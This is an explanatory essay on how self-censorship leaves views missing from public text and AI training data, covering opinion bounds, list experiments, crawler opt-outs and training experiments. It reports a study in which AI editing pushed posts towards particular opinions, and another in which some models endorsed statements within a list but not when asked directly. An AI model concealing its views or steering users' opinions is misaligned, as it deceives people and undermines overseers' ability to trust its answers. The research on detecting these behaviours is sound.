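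There is good evidence that AI can shift the opinions people see. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models tended to push posts in particular directions, for example in favour of feminism and against atheism. The team then used a mathematical model of a social network, in which each person keeps some attachment to an original opinion and otherwise moves towards what other people seem to think:

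new opinion = λ · (original opinion) + (1 − λ) · (average opinion others seem to hold)

Here λ is the person's stubbornness, and opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the simplest version, AI editing turns an opinion x into m · x + (1 − m) · ν, where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral. A smaller m means a stronger pull towards ν.

Suppose everyone starts at 0.40, λ is 0.2, m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8. A single edit moves a post only from 0.40 to 0.44. But people react to the edited posts, and AI edits their next posts too, so the small bias eventually turns mild opposition into very mild support, with opinion settling at about 0.51. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar amplification in simulations on real social network data, although real people may not update their opinions in this way.

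Their work covers posts that AI edits, and doesn't test whether people ask models what others think, or whether they believe the answers. The loop could also run in the opposite direction. Accurate statistics about other people's behaviour tend to reduce pluralistic ignorance, and the survey experiments suggest that models can estimate the spread of opinion fairly well when asked. A chatbot that correctly told the nurse that most of her colleagues shared her worry might make her more willing to post.

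To show that the loop exists, researchers would have to establish each step. They could randomly assign people to see a model's estimate of public opinion, an accurate poll or nothing, then ask how common they think each view is and record what they publish over the following months. If the model's estimate changed both their perceptions and what they published, researchers would still need to show that models err in a consistent direction and that people withhold enough posts to change what the next model learns.

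## How to measure the views that are missing

All these predictions depend on how much people choose not to write, which leaves no record to count. A bigger crawl doesn't help, because it collects more text from people who already write and none from people who don't. The views are missing not at random, yet researchers often assume that the people they didn't observe resemble the ones they did. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment.

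### What the silent people could think

Suppose 60% of a country's people post about politics, and 10% of those who post dissent from government policy. Dissent in the whole population is then

(share who post × dissent among them) + (share who stay silent × dissent among them)

The first part is 0.6 × 10%, or 6%. Nobody knows how many of the silent 40% dissent. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the second part is between 0% and 40%. Dissent in the whole population is therefore between 6% and 46%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proves that, when people's answers affect whether researchers see them, no method can narrow such a range without further information or assumptions.

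Election polls show how wide these ranges can be. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) examines a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters, and 1,532 of them (about 1.4%) took part. Among those who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points. If nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, the best estimate is 50.1%, with a worst-case error of about 49 points.

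Assumptions reduce that error sharply. If Trump's support among the people who didn't respond was between 30% and 70%, the worst-case error falls to 19.7 points. If it was the same as among respondents or up to ten points lower, the estimate becomes 49.5% and the error 5.1 points. But stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". In the first example, assuming that between 10% and 30% of silent people dissent would narrow the range to between 10% and 18%, but only for readers who accept the assumption.

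A worst-case range of 6% to 46% contradicts both the claim that most people secretly dissent and the claim that hardly anyone does. Some statisticians nevertheless consider such ranges too wide to be useful. William Cochran, who helped propose a similar calculation for surveys in 1954, later came to that view.

The upper limit of 46% may be too low, because it assumes that people who post are honest. If as many as a fifth of the posters who seem contented are hiding dissent, the limit rises to about 57%. The calculation also requires a count of people, not posts.

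*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proposes using AI-generated measurements to narrow such ranges. That could work where the model has independent information about the missing answers, but it would be circular here if the model had learned about public opinion from the same incomplete web.

### Asking people without exposing them

Researchers can get better information by asking people in private, but people may still lie in a survey. In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) explain that researchers should expect this only if respondents have someone in mind, such as an employer or the police, and believe that this person could learn their answer, prefers a particular one and could punish them for any other.

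A list experiment hides each person's answer in a total. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many nurses think a staffing rule endangers patients. It randomly divides a sample of nurses into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked a night shift this month", and each nurse reports how many she agrees with, but not which ones. The other group sees the same four plus a fifth, "The staffing rule endangers patients". If the control group agrees with 2.10 statements on average and the other group with 2.35, the difference of 0.25 means that about 25% of nurses think the rule endangers patients.

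A nurse who agrees with all five statements reveals her answer to each one. Researchers reduce this risk by including some statements that almost everyone agrees with and some that hardly anyone does.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 elections. The direct question and the list experiment gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had voted for someone because of the money. Respondents were apparently more reluctant to admit that the money had influenced their vote than that they had taken it.

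Privacy makes the estimate much less precise. With 2,000 people, a typical list experiment has a standard error of about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. The 25% in the nurses' example would therefore have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 33%. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in one of them, roughly halves the variance.

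A direct question can therefore be the better choice if few people lie. A later correction to the article, *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, calculates that a list experiment with 1,000 people gives the more accurate estimate only if lying distorts the direct answers by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Across 30 years of list experiments, the distortion was usually below ten points and close to zero for some subjects. But in 21 studies of support for authoritarian governments, direct questions overstated support by 14.2 points on average, so list experiments are most useful where dissent is dangerous.

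List experiments are poor at comparing groups. With 2,000 people, a list experiment can reliably detect a difference between two groups' views only if it exceeds 20 points. A survey of that size could show that students hide criticism of a visa policy, but probably not that foreign students are ten points more critical than American ones.

Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025), in *Unbiased and Accurate*, tested a method on 8,385 people in Egypt. Interviewers asked whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Respondents wrote the answer on an unsigned sheet, folded it and mixed it with other people's sheets in a transparent bag. The results closely matched those of a double list experiment but were much more precise. Using this method, the researchers found that job programmes had reduced men's plans to migrate, an effect the list experiment did not detect. Interviewers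 must meet people in person, which limits the method's use where such meetings are risky.

### From private opinion to a writing rate

The survey result can now be compared with what people publish. Suppose 25% of nurses think the rule is dangerous, but only 10% of nurses' public text about it expresses that view. Dividing the odds of the view in public by its odds in private gives

(0.10 / 0.90) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 1/3

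If crawlers and filters treat both views equally, this ratio is the relative writing rate under the selection formula from the first section. Each nurse who opposes the rule would then publish about a third as much candid text about it as each of the other nurses.

Because the survey is uncertain, the result is too. If the true share of opponents is 17%, they write a little over half as much as other nurses, and if it is 33%, they write less than a quarter as much. The result also depends on several assumptions.

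| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone decides who sees which list | The survey firm makes a mistake | Compare the groups' ages, jobs and other answers |
| The extra statement doesn't change the other answers | People undercount on longer lists | Run a second experiment with a harmless extra statement |
| People count the sensitive statement honestly | Some deny the view even in a total | No complete check exists |
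| The survey and the text cover the same people | Managers, bots or nurses abroad wrote some of the posts | Sample accounts whose owners are known to be nurses |
| The researchers recognise the view in text | Their software misses hints and irony | Have nurses label a random sample |
| Access and filtering are equal across views | Opponents gather on forums that block crawlers | Measure access separately for each group's forums |

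If the last assumption fails, the ratio can be badly wrong. For example, if opponents' posts were half as likely as other nurses' posts to be open to crawlers, closed forums would explain half of the gap, and opponents would be writing two-thirds as much as other nurses, not one-third.

Undercounting on longer lists can make fear look much stronger than it is. In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) used list experiments to test whether Russians were exaggerating their support for Vladimir Putin. In June 2021, 69% said they supported him when asked directly, compared with an estimated 46% to 48% using the lists. The team found a similar gap for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, even though Russians have little reason to misreport their views of him. His support was 56% by direct question and 34% by list.

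The method lowered measured support for Castro about as much as it did for Putin, so Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested. They could not rule out that some respondents had lied.

This undercounting exaggerates hidden dissent if the sensitive statement expresses support for a government, but conceals some dissent if the statement expresses opposition. In the nurses' example, an undercount of ten points would mean that 35% of nurses oppose the rule and write about a fifth as much as the others.

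Honesty is harder to check. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People* (2022) notes that researchers can't test for it statistically, because they don't know anyone's true answer. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes a partial test, which requires asking the same people both directly and through the list. Among nurses who openly admit the view, those given the longer list should count one more statement, on average, than those given the shorter one. If they don't, something has gone wrong, but the test can't detect nurses who hide the view both times.

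People may also disagree about which answer is risky. A nurse in management may hide her opposition to the rule, while a nurse active in a union may hide her support. *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* (2024) warns that the usual tests for lying can raise false alarms in such cases.

Even if the ratio of one-third is correct, opponents may write less for reasons other than fear. They may be busier, less interested or more likely to use chatbots. To find the effect of fear, researchers need to measure how the ratio changes when the danger rises or falls.

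### Watching what changes after a shock

An earlier section suggested comparing foreign and American students' posts before and after the State Department's announcement about visa holders' social media. Researchers could strengthen this comparison by separating political posts from others. Suppose foreign students' political posts fall by 30% and their other posts by 10%, while American students' political posts fall by 12% and their other posts by 10%. Political posts then fall by 20 percentage points more than other posts among foreign students, but by only 2 points more among Americans. The 18-point difference is hard to attribute to chatbots or boredom with social media, because both should reduce other posts too.

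Researchers can use the same design to measure withdrawal, by comparing a forum whose owner licenses its posts to an AI company with similar forums that have no deal. The student comparison will understate the effect if some American students also become afraid, and the forum comparison will understate it if members of the other forums expect a deal of their own.

Groups can also drift apart for unrelated reasons. Ibrahim and Zaki checked for this by repeating their calculation at earlier dates. Before ChatGPT existed, for example, Reddit's emotional support communities grew by about 11% a year relative to hobby communities.

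Even a careful study may miss modest effects. With 26 informational communities, Ibrahim and Zaki could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more, and more months of data would not have helped, because communities drift further apart over time. A similar study could miss a 10% fall, the cautious estimate for Wikipedia's terrorism articles after the Snowden disclosures. It would be even less able to detect the effect of a fear that grew slowly over ten years.

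### Following the same accounts

To learn whether people deleted old posts, locked them or began to write more carefully, researchers would have to follow a random sample of accounts, starting before the event, because total counts don't distinguish between these changes. They would need to save each post within hours, since Chinese censors removed most of the posts they targeted within a day, and then check weekly whether it was still public.

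Researchers can compare how often people delete posts criticising the government with how often the same people delete their other posts. If people in a group delete 15% of their critical posts and 5% of the rest, they are not just tidying their accounts. Researchers would have to separate these deletions from removals by moderators, which some sites label. To measure changes in tone, readers who don't know the dates could compare each person's earlier and later posts. Some people may have started using chatbots between the two, so researchers would also have to check for AI-generated text and correct for the detector's errors.

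A fall in deletions can mean that people have stopped posting anything risky and so have nothing to delete. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in counts of arrests and beatings. A government that frightens activists into inaction has nobody to arrest, and it may also hide some of its repression.

Titova and colleagues therefore combine reports of repression with opinion surveys to estimate total repression. For Russia, they find that visible repression rose between 2020 and 2025, while total repression was close to its maximum throughout. The estimate depends on their model of how governments and the public behave, and on people in Russia answering surveys honestly. For online posts, the equivalent would be to publish the number of deletions alongside the number of new critical posts and the results of a private survey.

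Following accounts also creates a privacy problem. Ibrahim and Zaki decided against it because their sample included communities for grief, abuse survivors and people in crisis, where a posting history could identify someone. Asking for permission is more ethical but can change what people write.

### Finding the sites that crawlers miss

All of these studies need a list of places to look. A list drawn from Common Crawl's archive leaves out many sites that refuse its crawler, and a study of withdrawal needs to count those sites. Lawenda measured the resulting error in Slovakia, whose registry publishes the names of all 493,505 domains ending in .sk. On the list derived from Common Crawl, 2.94% of reachable sites had an AI opt-out, compared with 4.30% of those in a random sample of 10,000 registered domains. The Common Crawl list therefore understated the share of Slovak sites that opt out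 by about a third.

Nearly all of the difference came from sites that block Common Crawl. They made up 2.75% of the sampled sites missing from its list and 0.35% of those on it. Other opt-outs were about equally common in both groups. Lawenda acknowledges that the result is partly true by definition, since a crawler can't record sites that block it. But nobody knew the size of the error before this measurement.

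Researchers should draw their lists of sites from domain registries where they can, though the Polish, Czech, Hungarian and German registries don't publish theirs. Reddit and a plumber's home page also count the same in a registry's list, as one site each. To find where nurses write, it would be better to ask a random sample of nurses which forums they use and then check whether crawlers can reach those forums.

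### Testing the link from text to model

None of these methods shows what a model does when a view is scarce in its training data. The direct test proposed in an earlier section would remove criticism from a corpus and keep everything else the same. A fuller version would remove several known amounts of one view.

Researchers could start with an old dispute that has plenty of public text on both sides, such as one over an earlier staffing rule. Suppose 20% of the documents about it express opposition. They would build five corpora, removing none, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of the opposing documents. Removing half would cut the opposing share to 11.1%, and removing 95% would cut it to 1.2%. Unrelated text would replace the missing documents so that every corpus had the same length.

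The team would also remove the same number of documents about the dispute, chosen at random, from each of another four corpora. This would separate the effect of an unbalanced debate from that of having less text about the subject. In a further version, the team could rewrite opposing documents in milder language instead of removing them, to imitate people who soften what they say.

The team would train three small models on each corpus, using a different random seed for each, and keep model size and post-training the same across all corpora. It would then compare three things.

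- **Knowledge:** Does the model know that some nurses opposed the rule, and does it know facts that appeared mainly in their posts?
- **Argument quality:** Nurses who opposed the rule read pairs of answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and choose the one that makes their case better.
- **Estimated popularity:** What percentage of nurses does the model think opposed the rule, and how often does it express opposition when it answers as a nurse?

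If the predictions in the last section are right, estimated popularity should fall as soon as the team starts removing documents, while the model's answers should still show that opposition existed until almost all of those documents are gone. If estimated popularity hardly changes after the team removes half of the opposing text, the concern about distorted popularity would be much weaker, at least for small models.

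Post-training might teach a model not to express a view that it has learned. List experiments can also help detect such views. *Hidden Topics* (2026) gave them to language models and found that Claude Sonnet and Gemini approved of some statements when they appeared in a list but not when asked about them directly. GPT-5's answers differed little between the two methods. Researchers could use both, though a model may miscount the statements it approves of.

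A university could afford the computing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens therefore needs 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations, or about 83 hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion a second. Training on each of the nine corpora from three different starts would produce 27 models, which would take eight such chips about 12 days.

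The human work would be harder. If the team's software recognises only 80% of the opposing documents, a fifth of them will remain in a corpus that supposedly contains none. Opponents' arguments would also remain in news reports and in their critics' replies. The team could avoid these problems by inventing a dispute and adding documents about it, so it would know exactly how many there were. But an invented dispute would lack the news reports and casual mentions that surround a real one.

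The results might not apply to large models. A one-billion-parameter model produces such poor arguments that judges may see no difference between versions. A larger one might learn the opponents' case from a few documents, or infer it from similar disputes. Repeating the test at several sizes would show a trend, but a model seven times as large, trained on seven times as much text, needs 49 times as much computing. A university also couldn't reproduce the extensive post-training that commercial models receive. And the experiment can't show how much text people are withholding, which has to be estimated from surveys and comparisons like those above.

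### What reweighting can repair

Once a survey shows that 25% of nurses oppose the rule but only 10% of their public documents about it express opposition, a developer could give those documents more weight. Out of 1,000 documents, the 100 opposing ones would each count 2.5 times and the other 900 about 0.83 times, so opposition would make up 25% of the weighted total. This would be easy because developers already repeat documents they consider useful, and it might correct a model's estimate of how common the view is.

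The model would still have only 100 distinct opposing documents to learn from. Repetition cannot supply an account of what happened on one ward if nobody dared to write it. It also gives more influence to whoever did write. If moderate opponents stayed silent and only the most committed wrote, the committed opponents' arguments would appear 2.5 times as often in training.

Developers rarely have a survey for each view, so they might weight posts by group instead, as pollsters weight responses by age or education. This works only if the people in each group who write hold the same opinions as those who don't. Suppose half of all nurses are agency staff, and half of the nurses in each group oppose the rule. Permanent nurses write 100 posts, and 50 oppose it. Agency nurses, who can easily lose shifts, write 20 posts, and only two oppose it.

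Of the 120 posts, 52, or 43%, are against the rule. Giving the two groups equal weight lowers that share to 30%, further from the true 50%, because most of the agency nurses who wrote supported the rule. Dominitz and Manski conclude that weighting is useless if nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, and cite earlier work showing that weighting can increase the error.

A developer could also use a model to write more opposing text, but the model would mostly rearrange arguments from its training data. New facts have to come from people who hold the view, for example through interviews or anonymous accounts that they agree to publish.

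### Indicators to publish each year

A statistics agency or university could repeat some of these measurements every year. It should keep the questions and methods the same, so that a change in the figures is more likely to reflect a change in what people write.

| Indicator | Data needed | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range of private dissent on a fixed set of questions | Share of people who post, and the views of those who do | Lists of people who dissent in public |
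| Relative writing rate of people with minority views | Anonymous survey and a sample of public posts | Survey answers that identify people in small groups |
| Deletion and locking rates for critical and other posts | Repeated copies of posts from a fixed sample of accounts | Copies of posts that their authors removed |
| Share of sites that refuse AI crawlers | Random sample from a domain registry | Names of small sites and their owners |
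| Error in models' estimates of public opinion | Reliable polls and the models' answers to the same questions | Low if the polls publish only totals |

The third indicator carries the most risk. Someone who deletes a post out of fear doesn't want a researcher to keep a copy, and a court or a hacker might obtain that copy. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) warns that releasing even the identification numbers of posts can endanger their authors in authoritarian countries. A government could also use anonymous results, such as figures that track an opposition group in real time, to justify action against protesters.

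Researchers can reduce these risks by keeping less data. When Ibrahim and Zaki checked Reddit posts for AI text, they never requested the authors' names, and afterwards they kept only each post's score, length, month, community and type of community. Lawenda replaced the domain names in the published Slovak sample with codes that outsiders can't reverse without a secret key. Codes protect posts less if researchers also publish the text, because anyone can search for a distinctive sentence. An agency could also delay publication by several months and leave out small groups.

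The agency should leave out small groups and report only on a whole region or profession, because a published figure for one hospital could lead its managers to the few nurses who criticise it. However, the broader figures would hide the loss of a single hospital's critics.
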